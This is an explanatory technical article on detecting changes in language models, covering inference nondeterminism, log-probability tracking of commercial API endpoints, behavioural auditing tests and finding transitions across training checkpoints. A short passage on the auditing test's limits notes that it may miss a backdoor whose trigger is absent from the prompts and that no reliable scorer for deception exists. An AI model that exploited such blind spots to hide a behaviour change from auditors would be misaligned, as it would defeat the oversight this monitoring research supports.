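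If the two versions use different tokenizers, the evaluator can compare the log-probabilities of whole texts, dividing each by the number of characters or bytes rather than tokens. This is slightly inexact, because a model can usually produce the same string through several sequences of tokens and the evaluator normally scores only the standard one. It also doesn't show how the versions differ at individual positions. Log-likelihood vectors, which list a model's log-probabilities for a shared set of texts, use the same idea to compare models with different architectures.

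## Telling a real change from measurement noise

Two identical requests to an unchanged model can return different log-probabilities. The divergence between responses collected on two dates is therefore rarely zero, and a small divergence is no evidence that the model has changed. To interpret a divergence, an evaluator has to know how much the log-probabilities vary when the model stays the same.

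### Why an unchanged model returns different numbers

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example that a computer evaluates $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ as 0 but $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ as 0.1. A language model sums long lists of numbers in every layer, usually in a 16-bit format with few significant digits, so a different order produces slightly different logits.

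On a commercial server, the order of additions depends on other customers' requests. The server processes requests together in batches, and the batch size varies with the load. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the processor, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The server would return identical numbers if it received an identical batch twice, but each customer controls only their own requests. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation.

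Other researchers attribute the variation to parallel computation itself. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the unpredictable order in which parallel threads run, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) cites whatever else is running on the processor. Thinking Machines objects that a graphics processor returned exactly the same result all 1,000 times it repeated one matrix multiplication. A second experiment is stronger evidence. With ordinary kernels and a temperature of 0, a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

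If server load causes the noise, it may change with traffic over the day, so a baseline collected at night may not describe the noise at midday. Providers also send successive requests to different machines, which adds further variation.

Fu and colleagues measured the noise by running the same questions 50 times alongside other, randomly chosen prompts, using four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and four types of processor. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position. For about 90% of these tokens, the highest and lowest probabilities over the 50 runs differed by less than 0.01 percentage points, but for roughly 1% the difference reached 5 points. The variation was largest for tokens with probabilities between 20% and 80%, and almost disappeared near 0% and 100%.

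The logits varied by similar amounts at all probability levels, so the pattern comes from the softmax. If noise moves one token's logit by a small amount $\delta$, the token's probability $p$ changes by about $p(1-p)\delta$ and its log-probability by about $(1-p)\delta$. With $\delta=0.1$, a token at 50% gains 2.5 percentage points and 0.05 nats of log-probability, while a token at 0.1% gains 0.01 percentage points and 0.1 nats. An evaluator who tracks log-probabilities will therefore see more noise in rare tokens than one who tracks probabilities.

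Noise also produces a KL divergence between two runs of the same model. Yuan and colleagues show one position at which two such runs chose different words under greedy decoding. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, they had 46.64% and 46.65%. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.002 nats, close to the 0.003 nats of the largest step in the earlier ten-step example. This position is not typical, because greedy runs first choose different words only where two tokens are nearly tied. But Thinking Machines also measured about 0.001 nats during a reinforcement-learning run, between the distributions computed by the software that generated the text and the software that trained the model.

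KL divergence is never negative, so averaging many divergences doesn't cancel the noise. Averaging the log-probabilities from repeated requests before comparing the versions helps more. If the noise is independent between requests, using ten requests per version reduces the spurious divergence roughly tenfold, because for small differences the divergence grows with the square of the difference.

Direct measurements of behaviour are also noisy. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Even with greedy decoding, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, but it did not vary when they used 32-bit arithmetic.

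Evaluators who run both checkpoints themselves can remove most of this noise. They can keep the hardware, software and batches identical, compute in 32-bit precision, or use fixed-order kernels. In Thinking Machines' test, fixed-order kernels raised the time for 1,000 responses from 26 to 42 seconds. Customers of a commercial API cannot do any of this, so they need a statistical test.

### Log-probability tracking

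Chauvin and colleagues designed their method, log-probability tracking, for this situation. It treats each log-probability that the interface returns as a random draw, and compares the draws from two dates as follows:

1. On each date, the evaluator sends the one-letter prompt "x" $N$ times, asking for one token of output and the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates.
2. The evaluator lists every token that appears in any of the $2N$ replies. Where a reply lacks one of these tokens, the evaluator fills in the lowest log-probability in that reply, since the missing token cannot have a higher one.
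3. For each token $i$, the evaluator averages the log-probabilities of each date, which gives $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$.
4. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between these averages over all $n$ tokens:

$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

This statistic gives every listed token the same weight, whereas a KL divergence weights each token by its probability. In the earlier three-token example, where an unwanted token rises from 1% to 10%, $S$ is 0.84 and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.147. If one token in a list of 20 rises from 0.001% to 0.01%, it adds 0.12 to $S$ but only about 0.0001 nats to the KL divergence. Equal weighting makes the method sensitive to small changes in the network's parameters, which tend to move all the logits a little, but it also makes the size of $S$ a poor guide to how much the text will change.

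$S$ is positive even for an unchanged model, so the evaluator needs to know which values noise alone would produce. A permutation test estimates this from the replies. The evaluator pools all $2N$ replies, divides them at random into two groups of $N$, and computes $S$ again. The evaluator repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of random divisions that give an $S$ at least as large as the original value.

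Suppose one token's log-probability was −0.50, −0.52 and −0.54 in three replies last week and is −0.59, −0.61 and −0.63 in three replies today. The averages differ by 0.09. Six values can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and only the real division and the same division with the dates swapped give a difference that large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. Three replies per date can never give a lower p-value, however far apart the two groups are, but ten per date allow 184,756 divisions and can therefore give much smaller ones.

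The permutation test doesn't assume anything about how the noise is distributed, but it does assume that replies from the two dates are interchangeable if the model has not changed. If one set was collected when server load was low and the other when it was high, a low p-value might reflect only the difference in load.

### How small a change the method detects

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that produces 58 altered variants of a model. They applied it to five open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, giving 290 variants. They made some variants by fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps, with each step using a single real conversation between a user and GPT-4. They made others by deleting a share of the weights or adding random noise to all of them. They mixed the test prompts with random user requests in each batch to imitate a busy server.

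They compared their method with two others that use only output text. MMLU-ALG compares accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and MET compares the wording of responses to 25 prompts. The table gives each method's AUC, which is the probability that its statistic is larger when comparing a model with an altered variant than when comparing the model with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

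| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test, input and output | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and MMLU-ALG overlap, so the benchmark doesn't establish that tracking is more accurate overall. Tracking's clear advantage is its cost, which is lower by a factor of more than 1,000. At the GPT-4.1 prices used for the estimate, one request an hour costs 14 cents a year. At that rate, a test with ten replies per date would need ten hours after a change to collect the later ten.

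The overall AUC averages over easy and hard variants, but tracking had its largest lead on the smallest changes. Its AUC was still at least 0.9 when only 0.1% of the weights were missing, while MMLU-ALG reached that level only when about 6% were missing, and MET only when half were. Tracking also detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Longer prompts hardly helped, as the longest of 16, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by about one percentage point over a prompt of just the letter "x".

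All three methods did worse on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the updates. In the smallest Qwen model, 256 steps of LoRA changed the weights about as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. But they used the same very low learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for both, and developers often use a much higher rate for LoRA. The behavioural study described below used a rate 200 times as high as theirs. The weak results may therefore reflect the tiny updates more than LoRA as developers use it.

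### 189 endpoints and 37 suspected changes

The permutation test, run hourly at the 5% level, would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. In their months of monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues instead computed $S$ every hour between two adjacent windows of 24 replies. They raised an alarm only when $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average. The first condition filters out small shifts, and the second prevents endpoints with noisy log-probabilities from constantly raising alarms. Since each window covers a full day, a daily cycle in the load affects both windows alike.

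This rule is much less sensitive than you might expect from the benchmark results. For $S$ to reach 1.0, the probabilities of the listed tokens have to change by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The three-token example ($S$ = 0.84) would not trigger an alarm, even though the unwanted token became ten times as likely. The rule might also miss a new model that a provider introduced gradually over several weeks, because it compares each day only with the day before.

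The monitoring flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download the weights. No provider confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

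Without confirmed cases, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many changes the rule missed. The strict threshold makes it unlikely that ordinary noise caused many of the alarms. But even a real change may not have made a difference that customers would notice. In one case, on the provider Chutes, the tokens' names changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokeniser.

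### Access to log-probabilities

Log-probability tracking only works where the provider returns log-probabilities. In 2025, fewer than a quarter of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned them. Chauvin and colleagues found that the models with log-probabilities there included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, all the available xAI models, and many open-weight models.

Such access can shrink without notice. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there, though not on OpenAI's own interface. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) still describes log-probabilities as available on only a fraction of public endpoints. The 2025 counts do not show which interfaces return them in late 2026, so anyone planning a monitor should first send the endpoint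 a test request.

The 2026 work also describes a substitute, B3IT, that needs only the output text. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose two tokens have equal logits and an update raises one of them by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an evaluator would need more than 100,000 samples to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so an output that used to alternate between two tokens is now almost always the same. On a prompt without a tie, lowering the temperature hides a small change, because the output stays constant before and after the update.

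Exact ties should almost never occur among real numbers. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they found to rounding and to run-to-run noise, which can change which of two nearly equal tokens is chosen. To find border inputs, they sent random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that gave different answers. They found at least one such input on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. On nine open models altered in the same ways as in TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, and 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Losing access to log-probabilities would therefore make monitoring harder but not impossible. Hidden reasoning is a separate obstacle, since two Amazon Bedrock endpoints did not return the model's reasoning and customers therefore never received the first generated token.

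Outside information has also confirmed a few alarms from text-based monitors. B3IT monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One occurred because the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters, according to its public changelog.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) report another confirmed alarm from their own monitoring service in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. The service sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the first tokens of the responses with a permutation test. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about a model at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The other confirmed alarm was caused by a different model, and neither monitor can distinguish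 a model change from a hardware change.

In controlled trials, Leshin and colleagues detected a new model, new serving software and a lower-precision number format on the next set of requests. They needed 18 sets to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. A reader of the responses might barely notice any of these changes except the new model. On some live endpoints, outputs shift too often to identify separate change events. When the service monitored the model Kimi K2 at the provider DeepInfra in November 2025, nearly every set of requests triggered an alarm, while the same model hosted by its developer, Moonshot, triggered none.

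### Testing for a change in a chosen behaviour

An evaluator who cares about one behaviour can score the responses and ignore hardware and tokenisers. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses a function to score each response from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The evaluator gives the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and tests whether the two distributions of scores differ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The test measures this difference as the largest gap in average output that a small neural network $\phi$ can produce between the two sets of scores.

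The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the behaviour has stayed within the tolerance. The evaluator starts with a wealth $W_0$ of 1. For each new prompt, $\phi$ receives the original model's score $b_t$ and the current model's score $b'_t$, and the wealth changes by a factor:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The evaluator trains $\phi$ only on earlier prompts, so $\phi$ can't be fitted to the scores used in the next bet. If the real difference is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the factor averages at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which never exceeds 1, so no betting strategy makes the wealth grow on average. The evaluator raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

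This limit holds even if the evaluator checks the betting test's result after every prompt, stopping once the evidence is strong enough and continuing if it isn't. By contrast, repeating an ordinary 5% test on 20 independent batches would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The limit applies to each audit separately, so someone who starts a new audit every week accepts a false-alarm risk of up to 5% each time.

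With a higher tolerance, the test needs more prompts to detect a change. For the wealth to reach 20, its logarithm has to rise by 3.0. If the bets add 0.02 to the logarithm per prompt on average and the tolerance is zero, this takes about 150 prompts. A tolerance of 0.0038 reduces the gain per prompt by that amount, so the test needs about 185. If the tolerance exceeds the real difference, the wealth tends to shrink and the test rarely raises an alarm, as intended.

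Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of the Llama-3 checkpoints closest to the original. More distant checkpoints needed fewer prompts, often a few hundred. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. This is consistent with the test's guarantee, but they repeated the comparison only 24 times per model, which is too few to show how far below 5% the true rate is.

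They also fine-tuned Llama-3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, and average toxicity rose in every case. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the amount the toxicity scores changed when they altered only the sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test flagged all five models. In a separate translation trial, 100 samples were nearly always enough to distinguish Llama-3 from a much better translator.

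Choosing the tolerance is the weakest part of the method. The estimated difference between two models grew as Richter and colleagues gave the network more data, and for two of the three fine-tuned checkpoints they examined, it was still growing when they ran out of data. A tolerance of 0.0038 is therefore meaningful only for a particular sample size, so an evaluator has to estimate the tolerance with about as many samples as the audit will use.

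Detecting a change in rare behaviour takes many more prompts than detecting a shift in average toxicity. If the share of unwanted answers rises from 0.1% to 1%, even a bettor who knew both rates in advance would need about 700 prompts on average. The real test has to learn from the few unwanted answers that occur, so it would need more. It may never detect a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, unless the prompts happen to contain the trigger. The test also depends on a scoring function, and nobody yet has a reliable one for behaviours such as deception.

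### What follows from an alarm

An alarm from log-probability tracking is evidence that something changed between the two windows, but not that any particular behaviour changed. The cause can be harmless, as in the Parasail case. An alarm from the behavioural test is evidence that the scored behaviour has changed on the chosen prompts by more than the evaluator's tolerance. It comes only after the current model's responses differ measurably, and it doesn't identify the cause either.

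Finding no change is also only limited evidence that a model has stayed the same. Log-probability tracking can miss a change that does not affect the first token. As an example, Chauvin and colleagues mention a provider that shortens responses at busy times by making the token that ends a response more likely. The behavioural test can miss a change in any behaviour the evaluator did not think to score.

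Because tracking costs so little, Chauvin and colleagues suggest running it often and investigating more closely when it raises an alarm. An evaluator could follow each alarm with a behavioural test of a few hundred prompts. But changes too small to raise an alarm would then go untested, so it makes sense to run some behavioural tests on a fixed schedule as well.

Neither method usually gives early warning about a commercial model. When a provider replaces a model in one step, the probabilities and the behaviour change at the same time. Hourly tracking can reveal the replacement within about a day, perhaps weeks before the next scheduled audit, but the new behaviour has already begun by then. An alarm can come before the new behaviour only if the change builds up gradually, as it may over the checkpoints of a training run.

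## Locating a transition across training checkpoints

A developer who saves checkpoints throughout training can ask both whether the model changed and when it changed fastest. Physicists ask a similar question about phase transitions, such as water boiling. They usually track one quantity that differs between the phases, such as density, but choosing it requires prior knowledge of the system. In 2024, Arnold and colleagues adapted for language models a statistical method from physics that avoids this choice. The method compares everything a model might write before a candidate transition point with everything it might write after.

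### Comparing the two sides of a point

The setting $T$ can be a training step, a temperature or a number in the prompt. A researcher samples texts from the model at evenly spaced values of $T$ and chooses a window length $L$. Each candidate point $T^*$ lies halfway between two neighbouring values. The researcher averages the output distributions at the $L$ nearest values on the left, and does the same on the right:

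$$P_{\text{left}}(x)=\frac1L\sum_{T\in\text{left}}P(x\mid T)\qquad\qquad P_{\text{right}}(x)=\frac1L\sum_{T\in\text{right}}P(x\mid T)$$

The researcher then computes how much the two averages differ and repeats the comparison at the next candidate point. Local maxima of the resulting curve show where the distribution changes fastest, and Arnold and colleagues interpret them as transitions.

Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation distance would both work here, but Arnold and colleagues mostly use a third measure, the linear dissimilarity. Suppose a classifier knows both distributions and has to judge which side a text came from. The best it can do is give the left side a probability of $P_{\text{left}}(x)/(P_{\text{left}}(x)+P_{\text{right}}(x))$ and the right side the rest. The linear dissimilarity is twice the average probability that this optimal classifier gives to the correct side,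 minus one:

$$D=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{correct side}\mid x)\big]-1=\frac12\sum_x\frac{\big(P_{\text{left}}(x)-P_{\text{right}}(x)\big)^2}{P_{\text{left}}(x)+P_{\text{right}}(x)}$$

The measure is 0 if nobody could tell the two sides apart and 1 if a single text is always enough to identify its side. For the earlier three-token example it is 0.040, because the classifier gives the correct version an average probability of 52%. Each text contributes a value between −1 and 1, so the estimate varies less from sample to sample than one that uses logarithms.

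The method is more general than a test accuracy curve because it needs no definition of a correct answer. An accuracy curve can also miss a change when the model reaches the same score in a different way. However, the researcher has to score every sampled text under all $2L$ settings in the two windows.

With $L=1$ and a small spacing $\delta T$ between neighbouring values, the curve approximates a standard statistical quantity, the Fisher information. This is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of a text changes with the setting:

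$$\mathcal{F}(T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(\cdot\mid T)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log P(x\mid T)}{\partial T}\right)^2\right]\qquad\qquad D\approx\tfrac14\,\mathcal{F}(T)\,\delta T^2$$

The factor is $\tfrac12$ instead of $\tfrac14$ for KL divergence, and $\tfrac18$ for Jensen-Shannon divergence. All three therefore give curves of the same shape when the spacing is small enough. Scores computed at different spacings are not comparable unless the researcher corrects for the factor $\delta T^2$. The approximation may also be poor for checkpoints thousands of steps apart, because the model can change a great deal between them.

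### The prompt about 42

The clearest test case uses the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?", with an integer in place of T. Arnold and colleagues sampled 10,280 ten-token answers for each integer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the divergence peaked sharply near 42 on every measure they used. The peak was narrowest with Jensen-Shannon divergence and broadest with total variation distance.

An idealised model shows how the window shapes the peak. Suppose it answers "True" with a probability of 5% for every integer up to 42 and 95% for every integer from 43. The linear dissimilarity is then:

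| Candidate point | 39.5 | 40.5 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 43.5 | 44.5 | 45.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L=1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $L=3$ | 0 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0 |

The longer window spreads the peak over neighbouring points, because the averages on one side mix both kinds of answer. It does not make the peak higher in the idealised case, but with real models, longer windows generally gave higher peaks.

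A chat-tuned version of Llama 3 also showed a peak, but the curves for the base models of Mistral and Llama 3, and for Pythia models of several sizes, were flat. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the base models seem unable to order integers. The flat curves don't establish this, because they show only that the output hardly depended on the integer, which could also happen if a base model continued the prompt as a list of quiz questions instead of answering it. A peak doesn't prove ability either, since a model that always swapped "True" and "False" would produce the same curve.

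The method also doesn't identify the cause of a peak. When the prompt was just an integer, all the Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokeniser encodes numbers in a range below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 as two. A researcher who saw only the curve might have looked for a change in what the models had learned about those years.

### Peaks in the training of Pythia

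Pythia suits this method because its developers released many checkpoints from each run. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) lists 154, at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Arnold and colleagues used the checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. They call the steps "epochs", although an epoch normally means a full pass through the training data. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,536 ten-token outputs for each prompt. The prompts were 20 passages of web text and seven very short strings, such as "I", "?" and an empty string.

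With $L=6$, the score for both sets of prompts was high at the start of training and peaked again near step 80,000. The first point with six checkpoints before it is step 5,500, so this curve cannot show exactly when the early change happened.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the KL divergence per token between small Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, comparing them at the same training step. The divergence barely changed until about step 16, then fell sharply until step 256 as the models learned how common each token is. From step 256 to about 2,000 it rose sharply because the models began to use context in different ways, and after that it fell slowly in the larger models. The first two phases fall between the first two checkpoints that Arnold and colleagues used. Fehlauer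 and colleagues warn that part of the pattern may be due to the learning rate, which was still rising in the early steps.

The training loss fell throughout all four phases, so a developer watching only the loss would have seen steady improvement. Each copy was getting better at predicting text, so the rise in divergence between the copies did not indicate failure.

With $L=1$, the average over the short prompts had clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. These are the temporary jumps mentioned earlier, which Arnold and colleagues treat as outliers because the new distribution did not last. They checked this by comparing the checkpoints just before and after each jump.

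A longer window reduces the effect of such outliers. Suppose one checkpoint generates only texts that no other checkpoint would generate. With $L=1$, the score on either side of it is 1. With $L=6$, the odd checkpoint makes up only a sixth of one average, and the score falls to 0.09. A lasting change of the same size would score 1 with either window.

The peak near step 80,000 is harder to classify. It also appears with $L=6$, but a strong outlier can leave a small bump in the longer window, so the peak does not prove a lasting change. The weights of one layer changed rapidly around the same time, and Arnold and colleagues suggest a possible link. The weights also changed rapidly near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 50,000, but it is not known whether these changes are related to the outliers in the output.

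Some outliers may come from errors in the saved files. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, found that the weights of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 116,000 were abnormally far from those at both neighbouring checkpoints. They suspect that the developers saved the file incorrectly. An error in that file cannot explain the peaks at other steps, but it shows why a single unusual checkpoint is weak evidence about training.

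Other peaks depended on the prompt, which suggests that the model learned different things at different times. A developer could in principle follow many prompts on separate topics without writing a scoring rule for each. Arnold and colleagues caution that larger studies still have to establish how the results depend on the prompt, output length and model.

### Why a two-sided window gives no warning

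The score at a candidate point requires checkpoints from after that point. With $L=6$ and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the score at step 80,500 compares the checkpoints from 75,000 to 80,000 with those from 81,000 to 86,000. To confirm a local maximum at 80,500, the developer also needs the score at 81,500, and therefore the checkpoint at 87,000, which comes 6,500 steps after the candidate point.

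The shape of the peak can hide this delay. In the idealised example with $L=3$, the score begins to rise at 40.5, two points before the change in the answers. It rises there only because the right-hand window at 40.5 already includes 43, which lies beyond the change. If the horizontal axis showed checkpoints instead of integers, this early rise might look like advance warning.

Saving checkpoints more often shortens the wait for later data. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the score for $L=6$ would need data from only 550 steps later. However, each window would then cover a much shorter stretch of training, so a gradual change could produce too small a difference to stand out. Setting $L=1$ also shortens the wait, but makes the curve sensitive to outliers.

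A one-sided version would compare the newest checkpoint with the average of the $L$ checkpoints before it. It could run during training because it needs no later checkpoints. Arnold and colleagues did not test such a version, but some of its weaknesses follow from its design. A single odd checkpoint would produce the same score as the first checkpoint of a lasting change. The next checkpoint would usually distinguish the two, but on Pythia's schedule it comes 1,000 steps later. The score would also be noisier because the newest checkpoint could not be averaged with later ones.

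With the one-sided version, the developer also cannot wait for a local maximum, and so has to choose an alarm threshold in advance. A fixed threshold would be hard to set because the normal difference between neighbouring checkpoints shrinks during training.

Developers of large models already make similar decisions about loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. In the run that *K2-V2* (2025) describes, the developers flagged spikes as they occurred. They let training continue after one narrow spike, but returned to an earlier checkpoint after a cluster of wide ones. How long a disturbance lasted guided their response, but a one-sided monitor can't measure that at first.

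*K2-Horizon* (2026) looked for early signs of loss spikes in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the current batch of data pushes on the model's weights. The norm was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike. A monitor that runs every 1,000 steps would almost always miss a signal that brief. Behavioural transitions are different from loss spikes, however, and may build up over a longer period.

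The same run also shows that released checkpoints can make training look more stable than it was. In the first phase of training the largest model, 69% of the spike episodes occurred on branches that the developers later discarded. A live monitor would have encountered all of the episodes, but a researcher studying the surviving checkpoints sees only those on the branches that were kept. False-alarm rates estimated from released checkpoints may therefore be too low.

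### KL trajectories through pretraining

Log-likelihood vectors, the lists of a model's log-probabilities for a shared set of texts, offer a way to follow the KL divergence through a whole run without sampling any text. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) introduced them for comparing finished models. If two models $p_i$ and $p_j$ are both good approximations of the distribution the texts came from, the variance of the difference between their log-probabilities gives an estimate of the divergence:

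$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_j)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\log p_i(x)-\log p_j(x)\big]$$

Suppose a later checkpoint raises the log-probability of half the texts by 2 nats and lowers that of the other half by 2 nats. The average loss is unchanged, but the variance of the changes is 4 and the estimated KL divergence is 2 nats per text. Unlike the true KL divergence, the estimate is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish the loss of old behaviour from the gain of new behaviour.

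Kishino and colleagues measured the divergence between neighbouring checkpoints of Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 10,000 texts averaging 972 bytes. During roughly the first 1,430 steps, while the learning rate was rising, the divergence was mostly above 10 bits per byte. After that, it was typically 0.05 to 0.1 bits per byte for checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, and late in training it fell to 0.01 to 0.05. For comparison, fully trained 410-million-parameter models with different seeds diverged by about 0.12 bits per byte.

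These values look small because they are averages per byte. Over the first 50,000 steps, the median divergence was 0.067 bits per byte, or about 65 bits (45 nats) for a text of average length.

Kishino and colleagues also measured how the divergence from a checkpoint grew with further training steps. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance between the weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The divergence in outputs grew much more slowly, as a power of the number of steps with an exponent of 0.15 to 0.33 depending on the model. With an exponent of 0.2, ten times as many steps increase the divergence only 1.6-fold. They suggest that the outputs diverge more slowly because many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs.

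Late in training, neighbouring checkpoints differ mostly by fluctuations that later steps partly undo. A monitor that compares only neighbouring checkpoints could therefore raise many alarms about temporary changes. It would help to also compare the newest checkpoint with several older ones and check whether the divergence keeps growing with the number of training steps between them.

The smoothness of these trajectories is not evidence against sudden transitions in training, because Kishino and colleagues assumed that the divergence changes continuously and removed data that seemed to violate this assumption. They left out the defective checkpoint, two runs with loss spikes, and the 300 texts whose log-probabilities had jumped the most between neighbouring checkpoints. Some of these texts were clearly abnormal, such as a long string of repeated symbols. But if a new behaviour affected only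 a few kinds of text, the same procedure might remove the texts that revealed it.

The excluded runs show that the measure can detect a lasting difference. At the final checkpoint, the two copies that had suffered loss spikes were unusually far from all the others, and an earlier study had also found their performance abnormal. However, Kishino and colleagues made this comparison after the spikes and did not test whether the divergence rose before them.

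Log-likelihood vectors would suit a one-sided monitor in other respects. Scoring all 10,000 texts took about ten minutes on one graphics processor for a model of roughly 7 billion parameters. The developer needs to do this only once per checkpoint and can then compare the result with every earlier one. A second random sample of texts from the same collection gave almost identical divergences, with a correlation of 0.99. Kishino and colleagues did not test texts from other domains, and their results do not cover changes that begin and end within 1,000 steps.

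Web text and books may also fail to show how a chat model answers its users. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) extends the method to prompt-response pairs. It scores each response conditional on its prompt, so the divergence measures differences in how models answer prompts rather than in how they continue text in general.

### Word statistics in a small transformer

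Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report an abrupt transition that does not appear in the loss curve. They trained a model of 3.6 million parameters on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, with single characters as tokens, and repeated the run with five seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, split them into words, and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

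They divided the generated text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct words in each. They computed the KL divergence between the distribution of these counts and a Poisson distribution with the same mean, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. This divergence does not compare checkpoints or token probabilities. For correct words, it rose sharply between epochs 230 and 250. Around the same time, the average length of correct words jumped from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked before collapsing.

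Hong and Hong interpret the agreement between these measures as evidence of a reorganisation inside the model, but the measures are less independent than this suggests. A window of 21 words cannot contain more than 21 correct ones, so the counts move away from a Poisson distribution as correct words become common, even if each word is correct independently of the others. Under that independence, the KL divergence would be about 0.003 nats with 10% of words correct and about 0.4 nats with 80% correct. A rise in the share of correct words could therefore produce much of the rise in KL divergence by itself.

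They also suggest that such statistics could give early warning of new abilities. In their experiment, however, the divergence rose in the same epochs as the visible change in word length, so it gave no early warning. Because the measure uses generated words, it also cannot show whether the token probabilities had begun to change earlier.

Hong and Hong acknowledge that they studied only one architecture and one dataset, and that character tokens differ from the word fragments that most language models use. Their rule for correct words can also mark real words as incorrect if they don't appear in the training text. Other decoding methods might move the apparent transition, and its connection to changes inside the network remains untested.

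## What the size of a divergence says about behaviour

A divergence above the noise level shows that a model has changed. It also limits how far any behaviour can have changed, through a result called Pinsker's inequality. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of the earlier and later versions over whole responses, and let $A$ be any set of responses, such as all refusals. Then

$$|P(A)-Q(A)|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

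Total variation distance is the same in both directions, so the inequality also holds for $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, and an evaluator can use whichever divergence is smaller.

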